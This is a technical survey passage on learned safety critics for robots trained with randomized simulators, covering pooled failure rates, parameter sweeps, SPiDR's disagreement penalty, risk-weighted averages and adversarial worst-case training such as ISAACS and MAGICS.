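Even if the robot passes all 3,000 tests, it may not be safe for every θ. Unsafe values could still make up as much as 0.1% of the distribution from which the tests were drawn, and this bound doesn't apply to other distributions. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026) makes a related objection to random simulation, that an estimate under one chosen distribution doesn't give the worst-case probability over all the distributions the designer considers possible.

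If the simulator also has sensor noise or random pushes, the bound limits the share of runs that fail, which can be far smaller than the share of parameter values that can cause failure. For example, if 2% of the values each cause failure in 5% of runs and the rest never do, only 0.1% of all runs fail.

The critic that Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) train in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* shows how difficult such rates are to interpret. It estimates whether a balancing policy can bring a Unitree G1 humanoid to a standstill within three seconds. They define its value as an expectation over sensor noise and randomized friction, body mass and motor-control gains, so it averages over θ by design.

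In simulated push tests, a monitor switched a walking robot to the balancing policy when the critic predicted trouble or its prediction was too uncertain. With pushes of at most 0.05 seconds, none of 4,096 trials ended in a fall, which puts an upper bound of about 0.07% on the fall probability. With pushes of up to 0.3 seconds, 8.9% of trials ended in a fall, compared with 12.2% without the monitor.

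Feng and colleagues attribute the remaining falls mainly to the aggressive randomization and noise. They expect a much lower fall rate on hardware because "a physical robot represents only a single instantiation of these randomized parameters". They also assume the robot's parameters lie well within the randomized range and its sensors are less noisy than the simulated ones.

The pooled rate doesn't establish this, though it is plausible for a typical robot if most of the falls occur near the edges of the range. A rate of 8.9% could mean that every robot falls in 8.9% of trials, or that 8.9% of the parameter values cause a fall every time and the rest never do. A single robot's failure rate can be above or below the average.

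*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy for emergency stops succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated episodes. In a separate test, the policy was triggered at a risky moment in 59 recorded motions, ten times each, and the failures were strongly clustered. The policy never failed in 45 of the motions, but in five it failed at least seven times out of ten. These results are split by motion and not by simulator parameter, so they can't show whether failures also cluster at particular values of friction or mass.

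### Sweeps and active search

A *parameter sweep* avoids pooling by testing one value of θ at a time. For each value, the tester runs many episodes and records the failure rate or smallest margin. For the car at 40 m, a sweep in steps of 0.1 finds crashes at frictions from 0.2 to 0.5 and safe stops from 0.6 upward. The averaged critic gives the same output at every friction because it doesn't receive friction as an input, so the sweep shows at which frictions its sign is wrong.

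*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores hard and easy parameter values separately, using the results of ordinary domain randomization as a proxy for difficulty. It excludes values that no tested method can handle, then counts how many hard values a new method makes safe and how many easy values it fails to keep safe. In a single safety rate, gains on one group could cancel losses on the other.

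The number of combinations in a sweep grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten values per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 combinations and eight give 100 million. Testing only the extremes reduces these to 8 and 256, but it reliably finds the worst case only if each parameter makes the task steadily harder in one direction. For example, a leg that resonates at an intermediate stiffness would pass at both ends of the range. Even a fine grid can miss a narrow unsafe region between its points.

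Active search concentrates tests on the parameter values where problems seem likely. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to training. The paper demonstrates it on a simulated lunar lander whose main engine strength varies between 8 and 20, with a default of 13. The task is harder at lower strengths and impossible below about 7.5.

A policy trained on landers with engine strengths drawn uniformly from the whole range failed at low strengths, even though a quarter of those landers had strengths between 8 and 11. Training only on this hard quarter gave better results across the range. Every policy in the comparison could land at strengths above 12, which make up two thirds of the range, so a score averaged over the range would have hidden much of the difference between them. Plotting performance against engine strength revealed the problem.

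The method uses a group of learned samplers to propose parameter values. The lander's current policy runs once with each proposed value and once with the default. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of run apart, and a sampler earns more reward when the discriminator recognizes its run as non-default. Another training term keeps the samplers from all proposing the same value. As the policy learns to handle a proposed value, it behaves more as it does at the default, so the reward falls and the samplers propose other values.

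For the first 650,000 steps, the samplers drew engine strengths almost uniformly. They then concentrated on high values until the policy performed well on them, and then on low ones. The resulting policy performed nearly as well as one trained only on a hand-picked hard range. Mehta and colleagues also tested two tasks on real robot arms, with 125 trials per method in each setting. Policies from the active method did as well as or better than those from uniform sampling, with less variation.

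The samplers are rewarded for finding parameter values that change the policy's behaviour, but these values are not always dangerous. An unusually strong engine can earn a reward even if landing with it is easy. A method for finding safety failures would instead reward values that give a small or negative margin.

Changing the sampling also doesn't stop a critic from averaging. If half the training episodes in the car example took place on ice, the averaged value at 40 m would fall from +9.4 m to −22.3 m, and the filter would brake. But if values were clipped at −5 m, the average would still be positive, at +6.2 m.

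Testers can use *importance sampling* to search for rare failures and estimate the failure probability under the original distribution. They draw hard cases more often and give each one less weight in the estimate. If they draw ice half the time instead of 10% of the time, each icy result counts 0.2 times and each dry one 1.8 times. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines this with adaptive exploration to find failures that ordinary draws would rarely produce. Because the estimate still averages over the original distribution, the list of failures found is often more useful than the estimate for judging individual parameter values.

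Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, use a related method to search over robot states instead of parameters. They train a monitor to predict whether an emergency stop will succeed, look for regions where its predictions are poor, and collect more simulated stops there. This gives the monitor more data near the boundary between success and failure. But the monitor doesn't take θ as an input, so its prediction at each state still averages over θ, however many states are sampled.

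A search can prove that the robot is not safe for every plausible model by finding an unsafe θ, but it may miss one if it stops too early or looks in the wrong places, so finding none does not prove that the robot is safe.

### When a failure probability is enough

A reasonable argument for averaging is that requiring safety under the least favourable parameters can make a robot nearly useless. The car would have to brake at 101.9 m on every road, about 79 m earlier than a dry road requires. Feng and colleagues reject the worst case for their humanoid on similar grounds. They argue that several worst-case disturbances together can easily overpower the robot's motors, and that the set of states counted as recoverable would become impractically small.

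A designer who accepts some risk can train the critic to predict the probability of failure instead of the average margin. Each episode then counts as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the result doesn't depend on how deep a failure is or how the margin is clipped. If the designer sets a limit of 1%, for example, a state is acceptable when the critic predicts that no more than 1% of runs from it should fail under the chosen distribution.

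Several recent monitors compare a predicted probability with a threshold. Sun and colleagues trigger a stop when the predicted probability of stopping safely falls below a chosen threshold. Long and colleagues require a predicted success probability of at least 90% and also use a second critic that estimates a safety value. Feng and colleagues train one critic to predict an averaged margin and another to predict the probability of failure, with a limit of 10%. On states produced by strong pushes, the failure-probability critic recognized 71% of the recoverable states, compared with 89% for the margin critic, but Feng and colleagues consider its output easier to interpret.

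In the car example, the braking point depends heavily on the limit. With a limit of 5%, the filter has to brake at 101.9 m, because the 10% chance of ice is too high. With a limit of 10%, it can ignore ice and brake at 22.7 m, later than with any of the averaged critics. A car on ice then hits the obstacle at 17.6 m/s. The probability critic is no safer than the averaged critics here, but its users know in advance that the limit allows one car in ten to crash.

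The limit on crash probability must also specify whether it covers a single approach, one car over many approaches, or a whole fleet. If road conditions are drawn independently for each approach and 1% of approaches end in a crash, the probability of at least one crash in 100 approaches is about 63%. If each car's friction is fixed instead, the same 1% average could mean that one car in a hundred crashes on every approach and the others never crash. The owner of one car and the operator of a large fleet might reasonably accept different limits.

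The critic's stated probability is correct only if its predictions match observed frequencies, a property called calibration. Long and colleagues report close calibration on motions outside the training data, whereas Feng and colleagues report that their learned critics remain uncalibrated. Sun and colleagues weight successes and failures differently during training because failures are rare. Like the fixed batch proportions that Ju and colleagues use, this weighting shifts the critic's output away from the true probability unless the output is corrected.

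The distribution over θ must also be credible, and one that works well for training may not be. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) optimized the mean and variance of each randomized parameter. They trained simulated walking and hopping robots in one physics simulator and tested them in another, which stood in for the real world. The optimized distribution improved performance over a default one by 102% on average for the hopping robot and 80% for the walking robot.

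The optimizer chose the training distributions that produced better policies, regardless of how often each mass or damping value occurs in real robots. A critic can therefore predict the failure rate under these distributions perfectly and still be wrong about the robots in use. For example, suppose a policy always fails on ice and never fails elsewhere. If 1% of the training episodes take place on ice but 10% of the real roads are icy, the critic predicts a 1% failure probability when the real one is 10%.

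## Measured safety violations after randomized training, and a penalty for model disagreement

A policy can keep to a safety limit on average across randomized simulators and still exceed it on a real robot. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measured such violations on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Its remedy makes training more cautious wherever simulators with different parameters predict different next states.

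### A limit on the average cost

SPiDR trains a policy and has no separate safety filter. It treats safety as a limit on cost, using a framework called a *constrained Markov decision process*. Each step brings a reward for progress on the task and a cost for unsafe behaviour, such as 1 whenever a joint bends too far. Write C_θ(π) for the expected discounted sum of costs, c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, under policy π and parameters θ, and J_θ(π) for the same sum of rewards. With domain randomization, the natural training problem is

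maximize E[J_θ(π)] subject to E[C_θ(π)] ≤ d

where d is the cost budget and E is the mean over the training distribution of θ.

Suppose the budget is 25, and a policy has a cost of 0 on firm ground and 200 on slippery ground, which occurs with a probability of 10%. The mean cost is 20, so the policy is acceptable in training, but on slippery ground the robot's cost is eight times the budget.

Costs, like the performance gaps that Chen, Hu and colleagues study, are never negative. So if a value of θ has probability p, the budget d still caps the cost under that value at d/p, which is 250 in this example.

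### A violation without averaging

As and colleagues give a small example in which every simulator is close to reality and the randomized policy still breaks its limit. A robot chooses between two actions and then stays forever in one of two states. One state brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other brings neither. With one choice of numbers, the probabilities of reaching the costly state are:

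| | Every simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier action | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Safer action | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With γ = 0.9, staying in the costly state costs 9 in total, and the budget is 5.4. Training selects the riskier action because it earns more reward and its simulated cost is exactly 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Its real cost is 6.3, which exceeds the budget. The safer action's real cost would have been 5.4, which is within the budget.

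The same construction works for any nonzero error ε of up to 1/4 in the probabilities. The excess cost is εγ/(1−γ), which shrinks with the error but never reaches zero.

According to As and colleagues, the violation is "not only due to the averaging cost constraint" but also to the mismatch between the simulators and reality. In fact, averaging plays no part in this example, because all the simulators use the same probabilities. Training against the worst of them would lead to the same action.

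### How model error adds to the cost

Their main lemma limits how far the real cost can exceed the simulated average:

C_real(π) ≤ E[C_θ(π)] + γL/(1−γ) × E[D_θ(x,u)]

D_θ(x,u) is the distance between the simulated and real next states after action u in state x. If the outcomes are random, it is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the simulated outcomes must move to match the real ones. The second mean is over the values of θ and the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in simulation, with less weight on later steps. L is the most the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states.

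The proof replaces the simulated dynamics with the real dynamics one step at a time. Each replacement shifts the next state by D on average, which changes the future cost by at most L × D. Adding up these changes over all steps, with discounting, gives the factor γ/(1−γ). If γ = 0.99, L is 10 per metre and the simulator is wrong by 1 mm at every step, the real cost can exceed the simulated one by up to 99 × 10 × 0.001, or about 1.

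The lemma requires a finite L for every policy, and a hard boundary can violate this condition. If a robot that stops just short of a ledge incurs no cost and one that rolls slightly further falls, the future cost jumps at the edge. No finite L exists unless noise smooths out the jump.

### The disagreement penalty

If designers knew the error term, they could add it as a penalty to the cost of every step. A proof by As and colleagues assumes that the penalty at each state and action is at least γL/(1−γ) times the largest distance between any simulator and reality. Any policy whose average penalized cost stays within d then also keeps its real cost within d.

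The theorem applies to whichever model is the real one. So if the penalty is large enough to cover the distance between any two models in the plausible set Θ, the policy stays within budget for every θ in Θ, even though training uses only an average.

The distance to reality is unknown before the robot runs, so SPiDR estimates it from simulated data. At each training step, the policy picks an action u in state x, and the episode's own simulator computes the next state. SPiDR also applies u from x in n other simulators with independently drawn parameters. It sums the variance of each state variable across these n predictions to get v(x,u). It then stores c + λv as the cost instead of c, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the episode continues from the next state its own simulator computed. Any algorithm for constrained training can use the resulting data.

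In a simulated task where a cart swings a pole upright and balances it, v generally grew with the size of the action. It was largest near the upright position, where extra caution is useful because a small difference can decide which way the pole falls.

The estimate is partly arbitrary, though, because it adds variances of quantities with different units. Measuring positions in millimetres instead of metres would multiply their contribution by a million. The estimate also counts ordinary randomness as disagreement. In the two-action example, As and colleagues number the final states 1 and 2, so the expected variance is 0.24 for the riskier action and 0.25 for the safer one, which makes the penalty slightly higher for the safer action.

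A second theorem relates v to the real model error. With high probability, the largest distance between any simulator and reality is at most

C₁v + C₂ε + terms that shrink as n grows

Here ε limits how much reality and each simulator may differ from the mixture of all the simulators, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is infinite if the real robot can reach a next state that no simulator produces. The C₂ε term remains no matter how many simulators the program compares. The proof also assumes a minimum spread among the predictions, since identical predictions would give v = 0 regardless of the real error. Its sampling terms grow with the number of states, which is infinite for a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

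On their conference poster, As and colleagues call ensemble disagreement "a good heuristic", which describes it better than "provable" in the paper's abstract. The proof of safety holds if the penalty is large enough, but the penalty λv might be too small.

### Tests on a race car and a walking robot

The race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The cost of a collision increased with the car's speed, and each step outside the arena had a cost of 1. The four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, followed commands to walk and turn, and each step in which any joint entered the outer 25% of its range had a cost of 1. For each method, As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation with five random seeds, then gave each policy five trials on the real car or ten on the Go1.

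Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the budget on both simulated robots but exceeded it on the real ones, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. The real cost under domain randomization was 6.2 times SPiDR's on the car and 26.1 times on the Go1, according to As and colleagues. These ratios overstate how far the randomized policies exceeded the budget, because SPiDR's costs were below it. On the Go1, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization and a different learning algorithm also met the budget only in simulation.

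Caution didn't reduce performance on the car. The randomized policies often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's slower ones did not and earned more reward.

The result depends on λ. As and colleagues suggest first choosing values that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. The engineer then tests the largest value on the real robot and lowers it until the measured cost approaches the budget. On the car, they tried 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and found that the policy trained with 45 solved the task within the cost budget. They argue that this procedure uses real data only to improve performance, because the first and most cautious policy is already safe. That is true if the initial λ is large enough, but choosing such a value requires knowing beforehand how accurate the simulator is.

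They also tried two simpler remedies. Lowering the training budget to 7.5 or 0 reduced the real car's cost, but not enough to meet the original limit. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that satisfied the constraint even in simulation. A lower budget also requires the same extra caution in every state, including those the simulator models well, much like a fixed increase in a safety filter's threshold.

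The other remedy was a wider randomization range. In a simulated version of the car task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9. The policies still exceeded the budget at every width. They think wider ranges may help on some problems but aren't enough when safety is essential.

### Six simulated tasks

As and colleagues also compared the methods when training and testing used different simulators. The six tasks were the race car, the cart and pole, a walking humanoid, a running four-legged robot, a two-legged walker and a point robot that moves among hazards. SPiDR stayed within budget on all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomization and training in a single simulator both exceeded it on every task.

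In every task, the test simulator differed from the training simulators in a way that the randomization did not cover. For the running robot, training varied the strength of some leg motors, while the tests also changed friction and torso density. For the race car, training used a simplified model without tyre forces, which the tests included. The results therefore combine the effects of averaging and model error, and can't show how much each contributed to the excess cost.

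The penalty worked on the car even though every training simulator omitted the tire forces, so the measured disagreement could not reflect them directly. This is probably because fast, forceful driving increases both the disagreement over known parameters and the error from the missing forces. Penalizing the disagreement then slows the car down, which reduces both. The penalty would not help with an unmodelled hazard that occurs during slow, predictable movement.

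To check whether the penalty was large enough, As and colleagues compared its average with the measured gap between training and test costs. The average penalty was larger than the gap on all six tasks, though only slightly on the walking humanoid. This check covers the total along the trained policy's path, so the penalty could still be too small in particular states.

In tests on three tasks with n = 1 to 128 extra simulators, the policies stayed within the safety budget on all three once n was at least 8. Up to n = 32, training took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomization because the simulators run in parallel. A full training run took less than an hour on a single graphics card. The method requires a simulator that can start from any given state, which is usually easy in software but impossible on a real robot.

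### A risk-weighted average

The main scalable alternative is risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU), which replaces the ordinary mean over models with one that gives more weight to bad outcomes (Queeney and Benosman, 2023, *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Their program collects data from a single simulator. For each recorded step, it creates five alternative next states by enlarging or reducing the change in each state variable by up to 20%. It computes a training target for each state, sorts the targets from worst to best and takes a weighted average. With the recommended formula, the Wang transform, the weights are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%.

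Suppose a safety critic used the same weights, and four of the five targets were +4 and one was −2. The ordinary mean is +2.8, and the weighted mean is about +1.2. The weighting makes the critic more cautious, but its value still indicates safety even though one of the five models is unsafe.

Queeney and Benosman prove that the weighting is equivalent to a worst case over a limited set of reweighted model distributions. In this worst case, an adversary can make bad models more likely but can't add models from outside the original distribution. It chooses new weights at every state and action, so the formulation doesn't keep θ fixed through an episode. According to As and colleagues, RAMU has no formal safety guarantee, which is true for a real robot outside the chosen distribution.

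Queeney and Benosman tested policies on five simulated tasks while varying one physical parameter, such as pole length or torso density. Each step had a safety cost of 0 or 1, with a budget of 100 over 1,000 steps.

| Training method | Policies within budget across the tests | Cost relative to standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard constrained training in one simulator | 51% | 1.00 |
| RAMU with an ordinary mean | 74% | 0.67 |
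| RAMU with risk weights | 80% | 0.51 |
| Domain randomization of the tested parameter | 76% | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization of a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 |
| Training with an adversary | 82% | 0.48 |

Randomizing the right parameter helped a lot, whereas randomizing the wrong one barely improved on standard training. Even with the right parameter, 24% of results were still over budget. Training covered only the middle half of the tested range, so this figure, too, includes conditions the policies were not trained on.

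RAMU's four-point lead over domain randomization comes from a single task. In the four-legged running task, 98% of RAMU's results were within budget, compared with 76% for domain randomization. On the other four tasks, the two methods' averages were nearly the same, about 76%. RAMU achieved these results without varying the simulator during data collection, which matters when only one simulator, or only the real system, is available.

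In the later comparison by As and colleagues, RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the simulated walking and balancing tasks but exceeded the budget on the simulated race car. On the real Go1, RAMU's policies followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial. This is weak evidence against risk weighting itself, because RAMU trained in one simulator with default settings, and As and colleagues believe the lack of domain randomization was the main reason it failed. The two methods could be combined, but As and colleagues did not test this.

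### From summed costs to safety margins

A critic that uses the discounted safety equation estimates the smallest future margin, whereas SPiDR limits a discounted sum of costs. A policy that crashes in every run can therefore satisfy SPiDR's limit if it crashes late enough. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 for a crash and a budget of 0.1, this happens from step 230 onward, when discounting reduces the cost of a crash to less than 0.1.

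A result similar to the lemma holds for safety values. Suppose the simulated and real next states never differ by more than δ, and the real safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance. Taking a minimum or maximum never enlarges a difference, so each update multiplies the existing error by at most γ and adds at most γLδ. The total error is therefore at most γLδ/(1−γ), and if the simulated value exceeds this bound, the real value is positive.

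This bound has little practical use when γ is close to 1, as it usually is in safety critics. For L = 1 and a model error of 1 mm per step, the required margin is about 10 cm at γ = 0.99 and about 1 km at γ = 0.999999, the value used in *Agile But Safe*.

A designer who uses SPiDR's penalty in a safety critic also has to decide where to subtract it. Suppose a robot drives alongside a ledge for 100 steps at a distance of 5 cm, and model error could move it 1 mm closer at each step. Subtracting 1 mm from each margin gives a minimum of 4.9 cm, because the minimum includes only one of the penalties. But the robot could drift 10 cm over the 100 steps and fall. If the training program instead subtracts 1 mm from the next state's value at every update, the penalties add up, and the value at the start is −5 cm.

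Even then, variance is a poor substitute for distance. Doubling the control rate gives the simulators half as long to diverge at each step, so the variance per step falls to a quarter. With twice as many steps, the total penalty is halved, although the robots' paths diverge just as far. The right λ therefore depends on the control rate. The same effect weakens the penalty in the braking example, where friction makes little difference in any one step but determines whether the car stops in time.

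A single step can also be safe for some values of θ and unsafe for others even when the variance is small. Suppose a robot moves towards a ledge. For 95% of the values of θ it stops 1 mm short of the edge, and for the other 5% it rolls 1 mm past it and falls. The variance in position is 0.05 × 0.95 × (0.002 m)², or about 0.0000002 m². On open floor, the same robot might end up 5 cm to either side of its target with equal probability. That variance is 0.0025 m², about 13,000 times larger, even though both outcomes are safe.

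If a fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, ordinary randomized training allows the move at the ledge because its average cost is 0.05. A critic that scores safe outcomes +1 and falls −1 would give the move a score of +0.9. The penalty would rule out the move only if λ exceeded about 260,000. With λ that large, a harmless step on the open floor would have a cost above 650, so the robot could not move at all.

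There is also a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that none of the eight sampled simulators has a parameter value that leads to a fall. In that case, all eight predict the same position, so the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero once the robot is over the edge, because every simulator then predicts the same fall.

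## Training against the worst parameters

SPiDR's penalty makes training more cautious, but the size of the penalty is a guess. A more direct remedy is to replace the mean over θ in the critic's target with a minimum. For the car 40 m from an obstacle on a road that may be icy, this replaces the average of +9.4 m with the value on ice, −61.9 m. The filter then brakes 101.9 m from the obstacle, early enough to stop whether or not the road is icy.

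The minimum doesn't depend on how likely ice is or how many stored records come from icy roads, and adding easy roads to the mixture doesn't change it. Clipping at −5 m changes it to −5 m, which still has the right sign. The minimum is harder to compute than the mean, because fitting a network to samples produces a mean automatically, while finding a minimum requires a search.

### Three ways to take the minimum

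The simplest construction keeps the worst of several simulated next states. From the same x and u, the program runs the simulator K times with independently drawn parameters and uses the target

y = (1−γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), V(x'₁), …, V(x'_K) }

If the K draws always include the worst θ, the critic converges to V_adv, the value against an adversary that can change θ at every step. The adversary can change θ because each V(x') already includes its own minimum over θ, which may come from a different θ.

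With few draws, some batches miss the worst θ, and training with squared error averages over batches with and without it. If ice has a probability of 10%, a batch of ten draws misses it 35% of the time. The critic then behaves as if friction were about 0.44, and the filter brakes at 46 m. With 50 draws per batch (K = 50), the filter brakes at 100 m, which is nearly the right distance. If a dangerous θ has a probability of 0.1%, a batch needs about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of including it.

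In the second construction, an *adversary* (a search procedure or a second neural network) searches once per episode for the parameters θ under which the current controller does worst. The program runs the whole episode with that θ and uses the smallest margin as the target. If the minimum is exact for every starting state and the controller is the best possible, the result is V_fix, the value that defines safety for every plausible model.

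This search requires many episodes because testing one candidate θ takes a full episode, and the adversary has to repeat the search for every state that the critic should score. The worst case may be a heavy load when a robot approaches a wall, but a light load when the same robot later reaches a ramp. If the adversary always picks the heavy load, the critic never learns what happens on the ramp with a light load.

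Alternating updates to the controller and the adversary can also cycle. In the hidden-ice example, the controller learns to swerve left, the adversary moves the ice to the left, the controller learns to swerve right, and so on. If the critic trains only against the latest adversary, it may score the state as safe after every change of direction, even though no single swerve is safe for both positions of the ice.

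The third construction lets the adversary choose again at every step, after the controller has committed to an action:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over θ of V(f(x,u,θ)) }

This is the *Isaacs equation*, named after Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games in the 1950s. The order of the maximum and the minimum matters because, if the adversary chose first, the controller could swerve away from ice that it can't detect.

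*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the discounted version of this equation is a contraction with factor γ, and that its solution approaches V_adv as γ approaches 1.

They also analyse a scheme that computes the exact worst-case value of the current controller, improves the controller, and repeats. The values rise from round to round and never exceed the solution of the discounted equation, so stopping early gives a conservative estimate. The proof requires finitely many states and an exact inner minimum.

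The method was tested on a point mass whose controller can accelerate it by up to 1 in either direction, against a disturbance of up to 0.5. In the worst case, the disturbance halves the available deceleration, which doubles the stopping distance from v²/2 to v². The learned boundary closely matched the exact one.

### Choosing anew at every state

Letting the adversary choose θ at every step makes the problem computable, but it can rule out states that are safe under every fixed θ, as in the changing-grip case. Suppose a load hangs from a crane with 50 cm of clearance on either side, in a steady wind that would hold it 10 cm off centre. The designer knows the wind's strength but not whether it blows from the left or the right. If the load is released from the centre and we ignore air resistance, it swings out to 20 cm and back indefinitely, so it is safe in either wind with 30 cm to spare.

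The Isaacs equation takes a separate minimum at each position. In a wind from the left, the load swings 20 cm to the right. At that point, the worst case is a wind from the right, which carries the load 40 cm to the left. There the worst case is a wind from the left, which carries it 60 cm to the right and into the obstacle. Each choice is plausible by itself, but together they amount to a wind that reverses with every swing, which the designer had ruled out.

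A set of models is *rectangular* if the behaviour at each state and action can vary independently of the behaviour elsewhere. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed the theory of such sets in the mid-2000s. Zhang, Jia and colleagues build on it in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025), writing the set as a product with one factor for each state-action pair. The crane has two possible models if the wind is fixed, but 2¹⁰⁰ if the wind can vary independently at each of 100 positions.

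Dynamic programming works on the larger set because the worst choice at one state doesn't restrict the choices at others, so minimizing at each state separately still gives the global minimum. With a fixed θ, friction at one state determines friction at the next, and the minima at different states may require different values of θ. The correct value then depends on what the robot has already observed. One swing of the load would reveal the wind's direction, but a critic that receives only the present state can't use that information.

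A rectangular set lets θ change from step to step, and how much pessimism this adds over a fixed θ depends on the task. It adds none for the braking car, because the worst sequence is ice at every step, which is also the worst fixed θ. On roads with patches of ice, the rectangular set is more realistic than a fixed θ.

### Between the mean and the minimum

A compromise is to average over only the worst outcomes. EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs the current policy in many simulators with randomly drawn parameters, keeps the runs with the lowest returns, for example the worst 10%, and updates the policy on those alone. The mean over the worst fraction of outcomes is called the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). If 10% of roads are icy, the worst 10% of runs all take place on ice, and the car's value at 40 m is the true minimum, −61.9 m. If only 1% are icy, nine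 in ten of the selected runs are on dry roads, and the value is again +9.4 m. The average over the worst tenth can stay positive when up to 2.2% of roads are icy, compared with 22% for the average over all runs.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) compared such targets on a simulated car that has to avoid a circular obstacle. A hidden disturbance shifts the car's velocity by up to 0.3 m/s along each axis and can change at every step. The critics learned from a *world model*, a neural network that uses camera images to predict a distribution over what happens next. One method trained an adversary to shift these predictions in the most harmful direction, within a set of plausible outcomes. Seo and Bajcsy also solved the problem exactly on a grid to count each critic's errors.

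| Training target | Unsafe states scored as safe | Safe states scored as unsafe | Failures with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| Mean of the worst 50% | 17.5% | 0.5% | 19.7% |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 8.7% | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| Worst of ten samples | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
| Learned adversary | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

The averaged critic missed a third of the unsafe states and almost never rejected a safe one, as one would expect from a mean.

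Seo and Bajcsy argue that taking the worst of ten samples performs poorly because a few samples can miss harmful outcomes. But in this test, the critic trained that way missed fewer unsafe states than the one trained against a learned adversary, and it mostly erred by rejecting safe ones. The world model predicts a bell-shaped distribution whose tails can extend past the true limit of 0.3 m/s, so some of the worst samples were probably impossible.

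### Training a critic and an adversary together

Pinto and colleagues popularized joint training of a controller and an adversary in 2017 under the name *robust adversarial reinforcement learning* (RARL). The controller learns to stabilize the robot while the adversary learns to destabilize it. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) adapted the idea to safety critics by combining it with the Isaacs equation. Its adversary chooses a disturbance d, which stands for any model error or outside force within declared limits. The adversary could also choose θ itself.

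The method trains three networks: a critic Q(x,u,d), a controller and a disturbance policy. Training proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a starting state and picks an opponent from a stored list of earlier disturbance policies.
2. At each step, the controller chooses u and the opponent chooses d. The simulator computes the next state x', and the program stores x, u, d, x' and the new margin.
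3. The critic moves towards a target computed from the margin and from Q(x',u',d'), where the current controller and disturbance policy supply u' and d'.
4. The disturbance policy changes so as to lower Q. It and the critic update several times for each update of the controller, which changes so as to raise Q.
5. From time to time, the program adds the current controller and disturbance policy to two lists and plays every controller against every disturbance. It records how often each pairing ends in failure and drops the worst performer from any list that is full.

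In step 2, the program stores d with the transition, and the critic receives it as an input. Records with the same x, u and d therefore have the same next state, so minimizing the squared error no longer averages over different physical outcomes. The disturbance policy provides the minimum by choosing the d' in the target. A little averaging remains because both policies choose partly at random to explore.

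Because the controller updates more slowly than the adversary, the adversary can adapt to a nearly fixed controller, which approximates the order of play in the Isaacs equation. The stored opponents address the circling problem, because a controller that has just learned to beat the newest adversary still trains against older ones, and more often against the more successful ones.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough for an exact solution on a grid. They used the exact worst-case disturbance as the opponent. A filter that relied directly on the learned networks usually worked but allowed some failures. Before accepting an action, a second filter computes every state the car could reach under any permitted disturbance while the learned controller tries to keep it safe. It rejects the action if any of those states touches an obstacle.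 This filter allowed no failures and was moderately more cautious than the exact solution.

The guarantee therefore comes from the run-time check. The learned controller only has to pass it often, and the critic could be wrong without making the car unsafe. The check requires a model with known error bounds and a way to compute reachable sets fast enough to use while driving.

Computing such sets is usually too slow for a walking robot. In 2024, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues introduced the *gameplay filter* for four-legged robots, which instead simulates a single match between the learned controller and the learned adversary. If the match ends in failure, the filter overrides the proposed action. Because the filter tests the action against only one adversary, a disturbance that the adversary never discovered can still cause a fall.

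### Convergence and deployment

Joint training can oscillate instead of settling. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu et al., 2024) treats it as a game with three players, in which the critic moves first, then the controller, then the disturbance. The disturbance learns faster than the controller, and each critic update accounts for how the other two would respond. In the type of algorithm that ISAACS uses, computing that response exactly multiplies the computation per update by about 10.5. An approximation reduces the factor to 1.8.

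Training provably converges to a *local minimax equilibrium* if the networks start close enough to one, the learning rates shrink suitably, and the disturbance network learns sufficiently faster than the controller. At such a point, no small change to the disturbance network makes things worse for the controller, and no small change to the controller helps once the disturbance has adapted. The proof does not establish how close the networks must start for a given robot, or whether a more harmful disturbance exists elsewhere.

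Wang, Hu and colleagues compared MAGICS with ISAACS by training a controller with each on a simulated Unitree Go2 robot, with pushes of up to 50 N, and then having a person tug at the real robot. The robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds with the MAGICS controller, under forces that peaked above 120 N, but fell with the ISAACS controller under a lower peak force. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a person can't repeat the same tugs at the same moments. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses MAGICS to train filters for robots that compete with each other, in a game with 62 observed variables.

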